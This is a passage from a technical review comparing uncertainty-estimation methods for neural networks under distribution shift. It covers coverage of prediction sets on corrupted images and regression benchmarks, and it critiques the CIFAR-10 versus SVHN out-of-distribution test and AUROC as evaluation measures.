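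Kompa and colleagues built 95% prediction sets from the predictions that Ovadia and colleagues had published. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with those for corrupted images averaged over all 16 types of corruption and five intensities.

| Method | Coverage, clean images | Labels per set, clean images | Coverage, corrupted images | Labels per set, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
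| Ensemble | 99.2% | 1.49 | 91.1% | 2.43 |
| Temperature scaling | 98.5% | 1.60 | 89.9% | 2.64 |
| Dropout | 98.7% | 1.58 | 88.6% | 2.31 |
| Variational inference | 97.6% | 1.56 | 88.1% | 2.16 |
| Plain network | 96.4% | 1.26 | 82.3% | 1.79 |

All the methods produced larger sets on corrupted images, but none kept 95% coverage on average. Ensembles had the highest coverage, and their sets contained fewer labels than those from temperature scaling, both before and after the shift. Dropout had lower coverage than ensembles but also smaller sets, which makes the two harder to compare. The two last-layer methods, at 81.5% and 81.7%, had about the same coverage as the plain network.

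The averages combine results for severe corruptions with results for mild ones, which hardly affected coverage. Up to the third intensity level, ensembles and dropout still had at least 95% coverage in half or more of their tests. At higher levels, coverage fell for every method.

On ImageNet, the sets grew far more, because there are a thousand labels to choose from.

| Method | Coverage, clean images | Labels per set, clean images | Coverage, corrupted images | Labels per set, corrupted images |
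|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 97.0% | 13.1 | 92.3% | 105.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 96.1% | 15.5 | 88.3% | 105.1 |
| Last-layer dropout | 95.5% | 10.8 | 86.9% | 88.0 |
| Dropout | 96.1% | 13.3 | 85.8% | 87.6 |
| Plain network | 95.3% | 11.0 | 85.3% | 80.7 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 93.3% | 10.6 | 77.7% | 66.0 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for ensembles in either table. On corrupted images, the prediction sets from ensembles and temperature scaling were the same size, about 105 labels, but the ensembles' sets contained the true label 4 points more often. The ensembles must therefore have ranked the true label higher. This could be because ten networks predict better than one, in which case an equally accurate single network might do as well. The ImageNet figures also come from only one trained model per method.

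Kompa and colleagues made a similar adjustment for set size across all the methods. At each corruption intensity, they fitted a straight line that predicted coverage from set size and counted how often each method lay above it. On ImageNet-C, ensembles were above the line most often at every intensity. On CIFAR-10-C, ensembles and dropout did well. The methods became more alike as the corruption grew.

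### Unequal starting points

All of these sets had a nominal level of 95%, but on clean CIFAR-10 images their actual coverage ranged from 96.0% to 99.2%. An ensemble could lose 4.2 points before it fell below 95%, while a plain network could lose only 1.4. These differences in margin make it hard to tell whether a method handled the shift well or started with larger sets than it needed.

If a shift doubles the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, coverage falls from 95% to 67% for one interval and from 99% to 80% for a wider one. The wider interval loses 19 percentage points instead of 28, even though neither interval was adjusted for the shift.

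Temperature scaling shows how large this effect can be on real images. Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on clean images, so it contains no information about the corruptions and can only make the sets larger or smaller. Yet it raised coverage by about 2 points on clean images (from 96.4% to 98.5%) and by almost 8 points on corrupted ones (from 82.3% to 89.9%).

Comparing relative increases in miss rate reverses the ranking. The ensemble's miss rate rose about elevenfold, from 0.8% to 8.9%, while the plain network's rose about fivefold, from 3.6% to 17.7%. Neither way of comparing the methods is obviously right. The results establish that an ensemble, used in the ordinary way, misses fewer labels on corrupted images than the other methods, but not that its sets adapt better.

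On clean MNIST digits, variational inference used larger prediction sets than it needed. Every method covered at least 99.7% of the digits, but its sets averaged 1.55 labels, while the other methods' averaged 1.03 to 1.06. On rotated digits, it covered 71.5%, compared with 51.6% for the ensemble. Its larger starting sets probably explain part of this lead but are unlikely to explain all of it, because its sets also grew more, to 4.9 labels against the ensemble's 2.1.

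### Regression intervals without a shift

Kompa and colleagues also tested regression on nine tabular datasets, without any shift. The methods ranked in almost the opposite order from the one on images. At a nominal level of 95%, coverage was between 39% and 92% for ensembles of 40 networks and between 36% and 92% for dropout. It was 91% to 98% for variational inference and 90% to 96% for ordinary linear regression.

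The ensemble and dropout intervals had low coverage mainly because they ran from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the networks' predictions, which leaves out the noise in the answers. On data from a power plant, the ensemble's intervals were a quarter of a standard deviation long and covered 40% of the answers, while linear regression's were about four times as long and covered 96%. Classifiers have less of this problem because their probabilities already allow for noisy labels. The regression results are therefore evidence against intervals built only from disagreement among predictions, but provide little evidence about ensembles that also predict the noise.

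Recent work still uses intervals of two standard deviations on either side of the mean. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) tests them on networks that replace physics simulations, with a target of 90% coverage. They covered 52% of the answers for an ensemble of five and 77% for dropout, while two conformal methods, calibrated on 200 cases, covered about 89%. The paper concludes that ensembles need many more members. Adding members may help somewhat, but the ensembles of Kompa and colleagues had 40 and still fell short of their target coverage.

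### Giving every method 90% coverage before the shift

Gustafsson and colleagues removed the difference in starting coverage. For each method, they computed the lower end $L(x)$ and upper end $U(x)$ of its intervals on validation images from the training distribution, and scored each image by

$$E_i = \max\bigl(L(x_i) - y_i,\ y_i - U(x_i)\bigr).$$

The score is the distance by which the answer falls outside the interval, and it is negative if the answer lies inside. They then took the 90% quantile $Q$ of these scores and used the interval

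$$[L(x) - Q,\ U(x) + Q]$$

for every new image. If $Q$ is positive the intervals widen, and if it is negative they shrink, so every method has 90% coverage on the validation images. The added constant also gives an ensemble that predicts only means some allowance for noise.

The benchmark has eight image datasets, two synthetic and six real. Each synthetic dataset has two shifted variants, one with answers beyond the training range and one with answers in a gap in the middle of that range. The real datasets have shifts such as new countries, new hospitals or another phase of the heartbeat. The table shows coverage on the test images. The ensembles had five members, and "Gaussian" means the network predicts both a mean and a variance.

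| Task and shift | Constant-width conformal | Quantile regression | Single Gaussian network | Ensemble, means only | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, no shift | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cell counts, wider range | 55% | 52% | 54% | 50% | 59% |
| Cell counts, gap | 64% | 64% | 66% | 68% | 71% |
| Chair angles, no shift | 91% | 91% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Chair angles, wider range | 62% | 66% | 62% | 61% | 62% |
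| Chair angles, gap | 66% | 70% | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 87% | 82% | 84% | 87% | 87% |
| Heart volumes, another phase | 60% | 71% | 73% | 71% | 80% |
| Brain tumour sizes, new scans | 89% | 88% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| Skin lesion sizes, another country | 71% | 72% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Cell nuclei, another hospital | 84% | 68% | 59% | 81% | 55% |
| Building areas, another region | 64% | 76% | 70% | 77% | 81% |

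All five methods had coverage close to 90% without a shift, but under shift none reached 90% on any of the six real datasets. The Gaussian ensemble's coverage fell to about 59% when the test images had a wider range of cell counts than the training images. Roughly half of those test images had counts the networks had seen in training. If coverage stayed at 90% for that half, it was about 28% for the rest.

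The Gaussian ensemble did best on heart volumes, skin lesions and buildings. On heart volumes, its intervals were also the narrowest on average on the validation images, so its lead there did not come from starting with wider intervals. It did worst on cell nuclei, even though its validation intervals were wider than those of the constant-width method. Its predicted variance may have fallen on images from the new hospital, which would have narrowed its intervals, while constant-width intervals cannot shrink. Gustafsson and colleagues say the cause is not clear.

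Averaged over the six real datasets, the methods' coverage ranged only from 76% to 80%. Coverage varied much more between datasets. Constant-width intervals, for example, had 89% coverage on brain tumours and 60% on heart volumes. The size of the shift seems to explain much of the variation between datasets. When Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of cell counts in steps, coverage fell each time. Across the datasets, coverage was generally lower where the average error had grown more, with cell nuclei as the clear exception.

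The study measured interval length only on validation images, so it cannot show how much each method's intervals widened after the shift or whether higher coverage required much longer intervals.

### Bayesian methods under realistic shifts

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared a wider range of Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of real tasks with natural shifts. The tasks include recognizing animals photographed by cameras in new places, classifying satellite images from later years and detecting toxic comments. For five of the six datasets, the networks were pretrained and then adapted to the task.

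Their measure shows the direction of miscalibration. It is the expected calibration error without the absolute values:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}.$$

A negative value means that the model is overconfident overall. For the one regression task, the value is the gap between actual and nominal coverage, averaged over several nominal levels. This average can be zero even if the 95% intervals under-cover, because intervals at other levels may over-cover, so the study does not give coverage at any one level.

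For convolutional networks, ensembles were clearly more accurate and better calibrated than methods based on a single solution, even when all the ensemble members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of their last layers. Seligmann and colleagues also built ensembles of Bayesian models, such as several dropout networks, but these brought only a small further improvement.

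On two text tasks, ensembles of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, brought almost no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started training with such similar weights that they all reached much the same solution. Variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method on these tasks, but on product reviews it was more overconfident than ordinary training. Both tasks used only DistilBERT, so ensembles may still help other language models.

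Ensembling usually lowered confidence, whether or not that was appropriate. When the individual models were well calibrated, the ensemble tended to be underconfident. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where the ensemble's coverage started furthest above the target level. Lower confidence helps when a shift makes the individual models overconfident, but it isn't evidence that the ensemble has detected the shift.

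### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Ensembles have largely kept their advantage in image classification. For example, the 2025 study by Roschewitz and colleagues still found a benefit under realistic shifts. The ranking of methods is much less stable on other tasks.

In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues compared twelve methods on seven engineering datasets under three conditions. The first was a random split without a shift. In the second, a mild shift, the old and new data covered overlapping cases in different proportions. In the third, the new data came from cases that were rare or absent in training, such as older concrete, faster ships or a new type of engine fault. The table shows average coverage at a nominal 95% for eight of the methods. It gives interval width as a fraction of the full range of the answers.

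| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, mild shift | Coverage, severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Conformal quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Variational inference | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
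| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Boosted trees with a normal distribution | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |

Six of these methods started at 96% coverage, so differences at the start cannot explain much of the spread between them. Under severe shift, dropout had higher average coverage than the ensemble, with narrower intervals. The order was reversed on corrupted images. The Gaussian process methods had the highest coverage but also the widest intervals.

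To judge coverage and width together, Lawal and colleagues used the Winkler score, also known as the interval score. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ with permitted miss rate $\alpha$, it is

$$(U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L - y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - U,\,0).$$

The interval score is an interval's width plus a penalty if the interval misses the true value, so lower is better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 10 to 14 therefore scores 4 if it contains the true value and 44 if the true value is 15. Under severe shift, a statistical test found no consistent difference between the methods' ranks by this score (p = 0.63), but with only seven datasets, it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, no method had the best score on more than two datasets.

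As in the image benchmark, the dataset mattered more than the method. Across the eleven methods that always gave a finite interval, coverage averaged 46% on the five datasets where the new inputs lay beyond the training range, and 81% on the other two, where mainly the relation between inputs and answers changed. Coverage tended to fall more where prediction errors grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

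Models built from decision trees predict a constant beyond the training range. For buildings with 40% glazing, two of them predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. The true average was 25.4, and the tree-based models' intervals covered only 2% to 4% of the true values. The deep ensemble followed the trend and predicted 24.5. Across datasets, its intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were too narrow overall. Rescaling them might be possible with some labelled data from the new conditions.

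Dropout's good result does not seem to generalize either. In a different out-of-distribution test, *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* found that dropout and a method based on Gaussian processes had the narrowest intervals and the worst coverage. According to the paper, dropout tends to stay confident on shifted inputs.

Chance can also change how methods rank, even without a shift. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained each method on 50 random samples of the same size and compared the methods' average scores. On a dataset of building energy use, dropout was almost certainly better than a deep ensemble when both had 50 training cases, but the ensemble was almost certainly better when both had 200. On concrete strength data, 200 cases were too few to tell which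 was better. On simulated data with 50 training cases, the standard deviation of coverage across samples was 4.7 points for dropout and 16.9 points for SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to weights saved during training. A ranking based on one small training set may therefore depend more on the sample than on the methods.

### A design that would settle the ranking

No study so far has controlled for starting coverage, compute and width together. A decisive comparison would first calibrate every method to the same coverage on held-out data without a shift. Ovadia and colleagues published their predictions, so this could be done for CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C without training new networks. The nominal level would need to be higher than the best classifier's accuracy, because every set contains at least the top label and its coverage is therefore at least the classifier's accuracy.

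The held-out cases must also be independent of the training cases. In the data on engine wear, Lawal and colleagues found that calibrating on measurements from engines already used in training lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 points, even without a shift, because the errors on familiar engines were too small. With medical data, the equivalent precaution is to keep all of a patient's images in the same split.

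Comparing methods at equal compute means counting both training and prediction. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, the ensemble needed ten training runs and ten predictions per image, while dropout needed one training run but 128 predictions per image. A fair comparison would give every method the same training compute and the same prediction compute, and would include a single larger network that uses all of both. *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems* (2023) shows why this matters. On simulated data without a shift, bootstrapped networks came a close second to a much more exact Bayesian method and used no more compute than a deep ensemble.

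The test data should include several kinds of labelled shift, with a separate result for each, because an average over datasets would hide a failure like the Gaussian ensemble's on cell nuclei. Researchers should also measure coverage within groups. Under mild shift, the deep ensemble of Lawal and colleagues covered 91% of cases on average but only 81% in the worst group. Researchers would also have to choose all settings before seeing the shifted data, and repeat the training on fresh samples. Choosing settings by their performance on the original data would not favour the right method under severe shift, because Lawal and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between improvements on the original data and improvements under severe shift.

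Finally, the comparison should report width on the shifted data next to coverage. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), which studies equations that a language model helps to find, comes close to this. For intervals with a nominal level of 90%, it reports the number of problems on which coverage stays at 88% or more after the shift, the interval score, and how much the intervals widened. But it averages width only over the problems that reach 88%, so a method that succeeds on just the two easiest problems could appear to have narrower intervals than one that succeeds on all of them. The paper warns that the number of problems and the average width must be read together.

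Two separate tests would make the results easier to interpret. The first would set all methods to equal coverage before the shift and compare their coverage afterwards, to show which method's intervals adapt best without further adjustment. The second would set them to equal average width after the shift and compare coverage, to show which method best matches the width of its intervals to the size of its errors. An ensemble might do best on the second test but not the first if its intervals were widest in the right places but too narrow overall. Rescaling the intervals with a few hundred labels from the new distribution could correct that, but it would not help a method whose interval widths are unrelated to its errors.

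## What the CIFAR-10 to SVHN test can and cannot show

All the coverage figures so far come from data where an interval or set could contain the right answer. That is impossible in one of the most common tests of uncertainty under shift, where researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10's ten classes of animals and vehicles and then give it house-number digits from SVHN. Both datasets have images of the same size, so the classifier needs no changes. It divides its probability among labels such as cat, ship and truck, none of which is right for a picture of the digit 7.

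### Why the test cannot measure coverage

If the digit in an SVHN image, such as "7", counts as the true label, no prediction set contains it, so coverage is 0% for every method, even one that always returns all ten CIFAR-10 labels. If only images with a true label among those ten count, no images remain and coverage is undefined (0/0). Either way, coverage cannot show which methods account better for their uncertainty.

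Other measures that need labels have the same problem. If every prediction counts as wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin, and the expected calibration error reduces to

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = \text{average confidence}.$$

For SVHN, Ovadia and colleagues therefore reported only quantities that depend on the predictions alone. In their coverage study, Kompa and colleagues used only altered images that keep their labels, not SVHN.

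### How the pair became standard

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used CIFAR-10 and SVHN to show how much each part of a new detector contributed. With an ordinary 34-layer network, SVHN's house numbers were slightly harder to detect as out-of-distribution than images from two photograph collections, with an AUROC of 0.899 for SVHN and 0.910 for each of the others.

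Three months later, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported that low density failed to reveal foreign images on the same pair of datasets. Its generative models, which learn a probability density over whole images, were trained on CIFAR-10 but surprisingly gave SVHN's house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test images. One of them, Glow, used 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 for SVHN, where fewer bits mean a higher density. An image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

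Two other types of generative model had the same fault. However, a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explain the difference by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

A small example shows how variance can do this. Suppose a model has correctly learned that every pixel value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Images from another dataset whose pixels have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 lie closer to the peak of that density, so they need about 0.54 fewer bits per dimension than the training images. A model of the narrower distribution needs about 2.2 more bits per dimension for the wider images than for its own.

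Ovadia and colleagues included SVHN in their 2019 comparison alongside the corrupted images, and *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, January 2026) still followed the same protocol. According to *Perturb and Correct* (2026), the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark lists SVHN as one of four "far" foreign datasets for CIFAR-10. Its "near" datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, contain photographs of other objects.

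### Confidence, entropy and set size

Researchers instead check whether the classifier becomes less certain. One measure is the average confidence and another is the entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k = \ln K - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u),$$

where $u$ gives each of the $K$ labels a probability of $1/K$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only if $p = u$, so entropy is highest for a uniform prediction. With ten labels, the maximum is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

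The usual ideal for a house number is a uniform prediction, since nothing in the image favours one animal or vehicle over another. Each of the ten labels then has a probability of 0.1, and any nine total only 0.90, so the 95% set must contain all ten. The table compares this ideal with two other predictions.

| Prediction for a house number | Confidence | Entropy | Labels in the 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|
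| 0.1 for each label | 0.10 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Truck 0.50, the others equal | 0.50 | 1.79 | 10 |
| Truck 0.99, the others equal | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1 |

Set size does not distinguish the first two predictions. A 95% set includes all ten labels whenever the least probable label has a probability above 0.05, so the most probable label can have a probability of up to 0.55.

The ideal assumes that the classifier must choose among the ten labels. A classifier with an extra label for "none of these" could give a better answer, but training it may require examples of images that fit none of the ten. Ovadia and colleagues left out such methods because the methods rely on different assumptions about the data.

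Some methods aim for the uniform prediction directly. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, combine a classifier's probability $q_k(x)$ with an estimated count $m(x)$ of training cases near the input, which is the size of the training set times the estimated density at $x$. With one imaginary prior case per label, the prediction is

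$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + m(x)\,q_k(x)}{10 + m(x)}.$$

If the classifier gives truck a probability of 0.99, the combined probability of truck is 0.98 with a count of 1,000 and 0.55 with a count of 10. With a count of zero, every label gets 0.1. The count depends on the density estimate, and a density model with the fault that Nalisnick and colleagues found would assign house numbers a higher count than real CIFAR-10 images, leaving the classifier's confidence almost unchanged.

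### AUROC measures ranking only

The most common summary is AUROC. If $u(x)$ is an uncertainty score, such as one minus the confidence, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P\{u(x_{\text{SVHN}}) > u(x_{\text{CIFAR}})\} + \tfrac{1}{2}P\{u(x_{\text{SVHN}}) = u(x_{\text{CIFAR}})\},$$

for one randomly chosen image from each dataset. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it ignores calibration. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 99.9% on every CIFAR-10 image and 99% on every house number. AUROC is 1 because every house number has a higher uncertainty than every CIFAR-10 image. But the 95% prediction set for each house number contains a single wrong label, an animal or a vehicle.

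A more sensible classifier can score lower. Suppose another classifier gives a uniform prediction for every house number and for the 10% of CIFAR-10 images that are too unclear to identify. Those images tie with the house numbers, and the other 90% get more confident predictions. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. AUROC penalizes uncertain predictions on CIFAR-10 images, even where the uncertainty is justified.

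In practice, too, one method can rank inputs better than another and still be worse calibrated. With CIFAR-100 as the foreign dataset, *VOLTA* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for dropout and 0.861 for a method based on hyperbolic geometry, but only 0.802 for the paper's own method. Dropout and the hyperbolic method both had an expected calibration error above 0.04, considerably worse than that of the paper's own method.

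### Scores from 2021 to 2026

In April 2021, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reported these AUROC values for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10:

| Foreign images | Deep ensemble | HMC | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.853 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.882 |

HMC is the accurate but expensive method of Bayesian sampling. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialized detectors. ODIN computes confidence after rescaling the classifier's scores with a temperature and slightly altering the image. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features $h(x)$ lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, allowing for the spread $\Sigma$ of the features:

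$$u(x) = \min_c\,\bigl(h(x) - \mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x) - \mu_c\bigr).$$

The large lead of both detectors on SVHN almost disappears on CIFAR-100, where ODIN is level with HMC.

Later scores range from 0.745 to 0.972. In March 2025, Kim and colleagues obtained 0.745 to 0.790 with four standard stochastic-gradient samplers and 0.832 with their parameter-expanded version. One of the standard samplers trailed the new version by 0.042, but its score had a standard deviation of 0.051 over four runs. In January 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues measured 0.893 for a single 18-layer network and 0.924 for an ensemble of four. In October 2026, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* tested five methods that predict a set of probability distributions instead of one. Four of them scored between 0.969 and 0.972, and the fifth, a Bayesian version, scored 0.892.

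These figures do not show steady progress in estimating uncertainty. The single network of 2026 beat the 50-network ensemble of 2021, which Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had trained without data augmentation. A network's design and training can therefore matter more than the uncertainty method, so AUROC values from different papers do not reliably show which method is better. The test also no longer separates the highest-scoring methods. The four best credal methods differ by 0.003, while their standard deviations over three runs are as high as 0.007.

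### Detectors tuned on the test images

The ODIN and Mahalanobis scores match, to three decimal places, the results Lee and colleagues published in 2018 for their 34-layer network, so they probably do not come from the 20-layer network used for HMC and the ensemble. Lee and colleagues obtained those results after tuning both detectors on 1,000 SVHN images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but in real use nobody has a sample of the foreign images in advance.

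They also tuned the detectors without SVHN. The foreign examples were instead CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the classifier. The Mahalanobis score fell from 0.991 to 0.955. ODIN fell from 0.967 to 0.865, below the 0.899 that plain confidence achieves without any tuning. On a second network, ODIN lost less and, at 0.928, stayed ahead of plain confidence.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much such tuning inflates scores. They fitted each detector once with images from the foreign dataset it would be tested on, and once with images from other foreign datasets only. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a linear detector that used all the network's features had an AUROC of 0.945 when fitted with images from the test dataset and 0.747 without them. A score that required no fitting reached 0.808. The detector had mostly learned to recognize particular datasets.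 Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate scores. The study did not include CIFAR-10 classifiers, but the drop in ODIN's score suggests they have the same problem.

### Two reversals

Methods can rank in opposite orders on the SVHN test and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. HMC beat the deep ensemble on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853, but was about six points less accurate on CIFAR-10-C. Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on SVHN in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, but on corrupted images it had higher calibration error and lower coverage than the ensemble.

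A plausible explanation for HMC's reversal is that unfamiliar inputs can activate the random values of unused weights in its sampled networks, which makes the networks disagree. When the input is a house number, disagreement improves the test score by lowering the average confidence, and it can't cause a labeling error because no CIFAR-10 label is correct. But the same effect can make HMC mislabel a noisy picture of a cat. HMC's advantage on SVHN is also fairly small. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and it shrinks to 0.004 on CIFAR-100.

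Temperature scaling raises entropy by flattening every prediction, whatever the image shows. With an extremely large temperature, every SVHN and CIFAR-10 image would get almost the maximum entropy of 2.30, and every 95% set would contain all ten labels. High entropy on SVHN alone is therefore no evidence that a method can recognize unfamiliar images.

The two tests sometimes agree. In the results of Zamyatin and colleagues, the ensemble led on both. They also tested BatchEnsemble, which uses fewer computing resources and whose members share most of their weights. The fourth column shows the fraction of house numbers a system would accept at the confidence threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The last column shows results for the strongest corruptions.

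| Method | AUROC, SVHN | Entropy, SVHN | House numbers accepted | ECE, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.893 | 0.48 | 32% | 0.323 |
| Dropout | 0.884 | 0.61 | 32% | 0.251 |
| BatchEnsemble of four | 0.888 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.308 |
| Deep ensemble of four | 0.924 | 0.83 | 20% | 0.206 |

Dropout was clearly better calibrated than the single network on corrupted images, but its AUROC on SVHN was no better. Dropout raised entropy on the ordinary images too, from 0.07 to 0.12.

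Even the ensemble fell far short of the ideal, which is an even split between all ten labels. Its entropy of 0.83 is equivalent to an even split between about 2.3 labels. On the corrupted images, the ensemble was right 57.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.206, so doing best on the SVHN test did not mean that its probabilities were reliable under a shift.

Detecting corrupted images is also a different task from detecting house numbers. Jiménez and colleagues mixed ordinary CIFAR-10 images with noisy ones and found that deep ensembles were worse at detecting the noisy images than at detecting SVHN images. Noisy images still resemble the training images, and high entropy can mean either that an image is unfamiliar or that it is only ambiguous.

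### Choosing a method with the test

AUROC on this pair depends only on a classifier's predictions for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Two classifiers could make identical predictions on both datasets and still have very different coverage on foggy photographs. AUROC can therefore guide the choice of a method for its coverage only if there is evidence that methods with higher AUROC also keep more coverage, and the two reversals are evidence against that link. The choice should be based on labelled data with a shift similar to the expected one.

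The test is more relevant when a system will receive foreign images and can decline to answer. Suppose it receives equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, answers 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, and has 97% coverage on those. The ensemble in the table would also answer 20% of the house numbers. If each of these counts as a miss, coverage over all answered images is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.97}{0.95 + 0.20} \approx 80\%.$$

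For the single network, which accepts 32% of the house numbers, the figure is about 73%. Better detection raises this figure even though coverage on the house numbers is zero. For such a system, the fraction of foreign images accepted at a fixed threshold is more informative than AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use.

One foreign dataset is not enough for this purpose either. *Perturb and Correct* reports that, at the same kind of threshold, an ensemble of five accepted 19% of images from the four far datasets but 40% from the two near ones. A system that will receive images of unfamiliar animals therefore needs to be tested on such images.

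### The defence of the test

The test is easy to run because it needs no new labels or retraining, and one pass over 26,032 small images produces all the measures. It has also been used for a long time, so a new method is easy to compare with older ones, although the comparison is fair only if the networks and training are the same.

The best argument for the test is that it sets a minimum standard. People can easily tell a house number from a frog, and a system that treats both with equal confidence should not handle unfamiliar images without human oversight. The test has also exposed real faults. It provided some of the first evidence that generative models might fail to recognize foreign images by their low density, which many researchers before 2018 had expected them to do. In the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer did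 worse than a plain network on SVHN and no better on text from a foreign source. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in many ways that are easy to detect.

### Tests with shared labels

Measuring coverage requires shifted images whose true labels are among the classifier's classes. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but has monkeys instead of frogs, so one can remove the monkeys and compute coverage on the rest. The classifier may still include "frog" in its prediction sets, which makes them larger without increasing coverage.

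CINIC-10, which Abe and colleagues used to compare ensembles with single networks, has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, so any label in a prediction set could be correct. But it also includes the CIFAR-10 images, even the training images, so a test of shift has to use only the images from ImageNet. Moving from CIFAR-10 to those images is closer to an ordinary shift in use than moving from CIFAR-10 to SVHN's digits.

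SVHN becomes a suitable test set if the classifier learns digits instead of animals and vehicles. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN images that they had cropped and converted to greyscale. HMC had beaten the deep ensemble at flagging SVHN images after training on CIFAR-10, but it trailed the ensemble by almost 20 points in classifying them with a convolutional network trained on MNIST.

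These experiments measured accuracy, but the same predictions would also give coverage and set size. They could also show whether AUROC is a useful substitute for coverage. One would train several methods on MNIST, rank them by how well they separate MNIST from SVHN, and compare that ranking with their ranking by coverage on SVHN. With 26,032 labelled house numbers, the sampling error in each coverage figure would be about 0.3 percentage points, though coverage would also vary somewhat between training runs.
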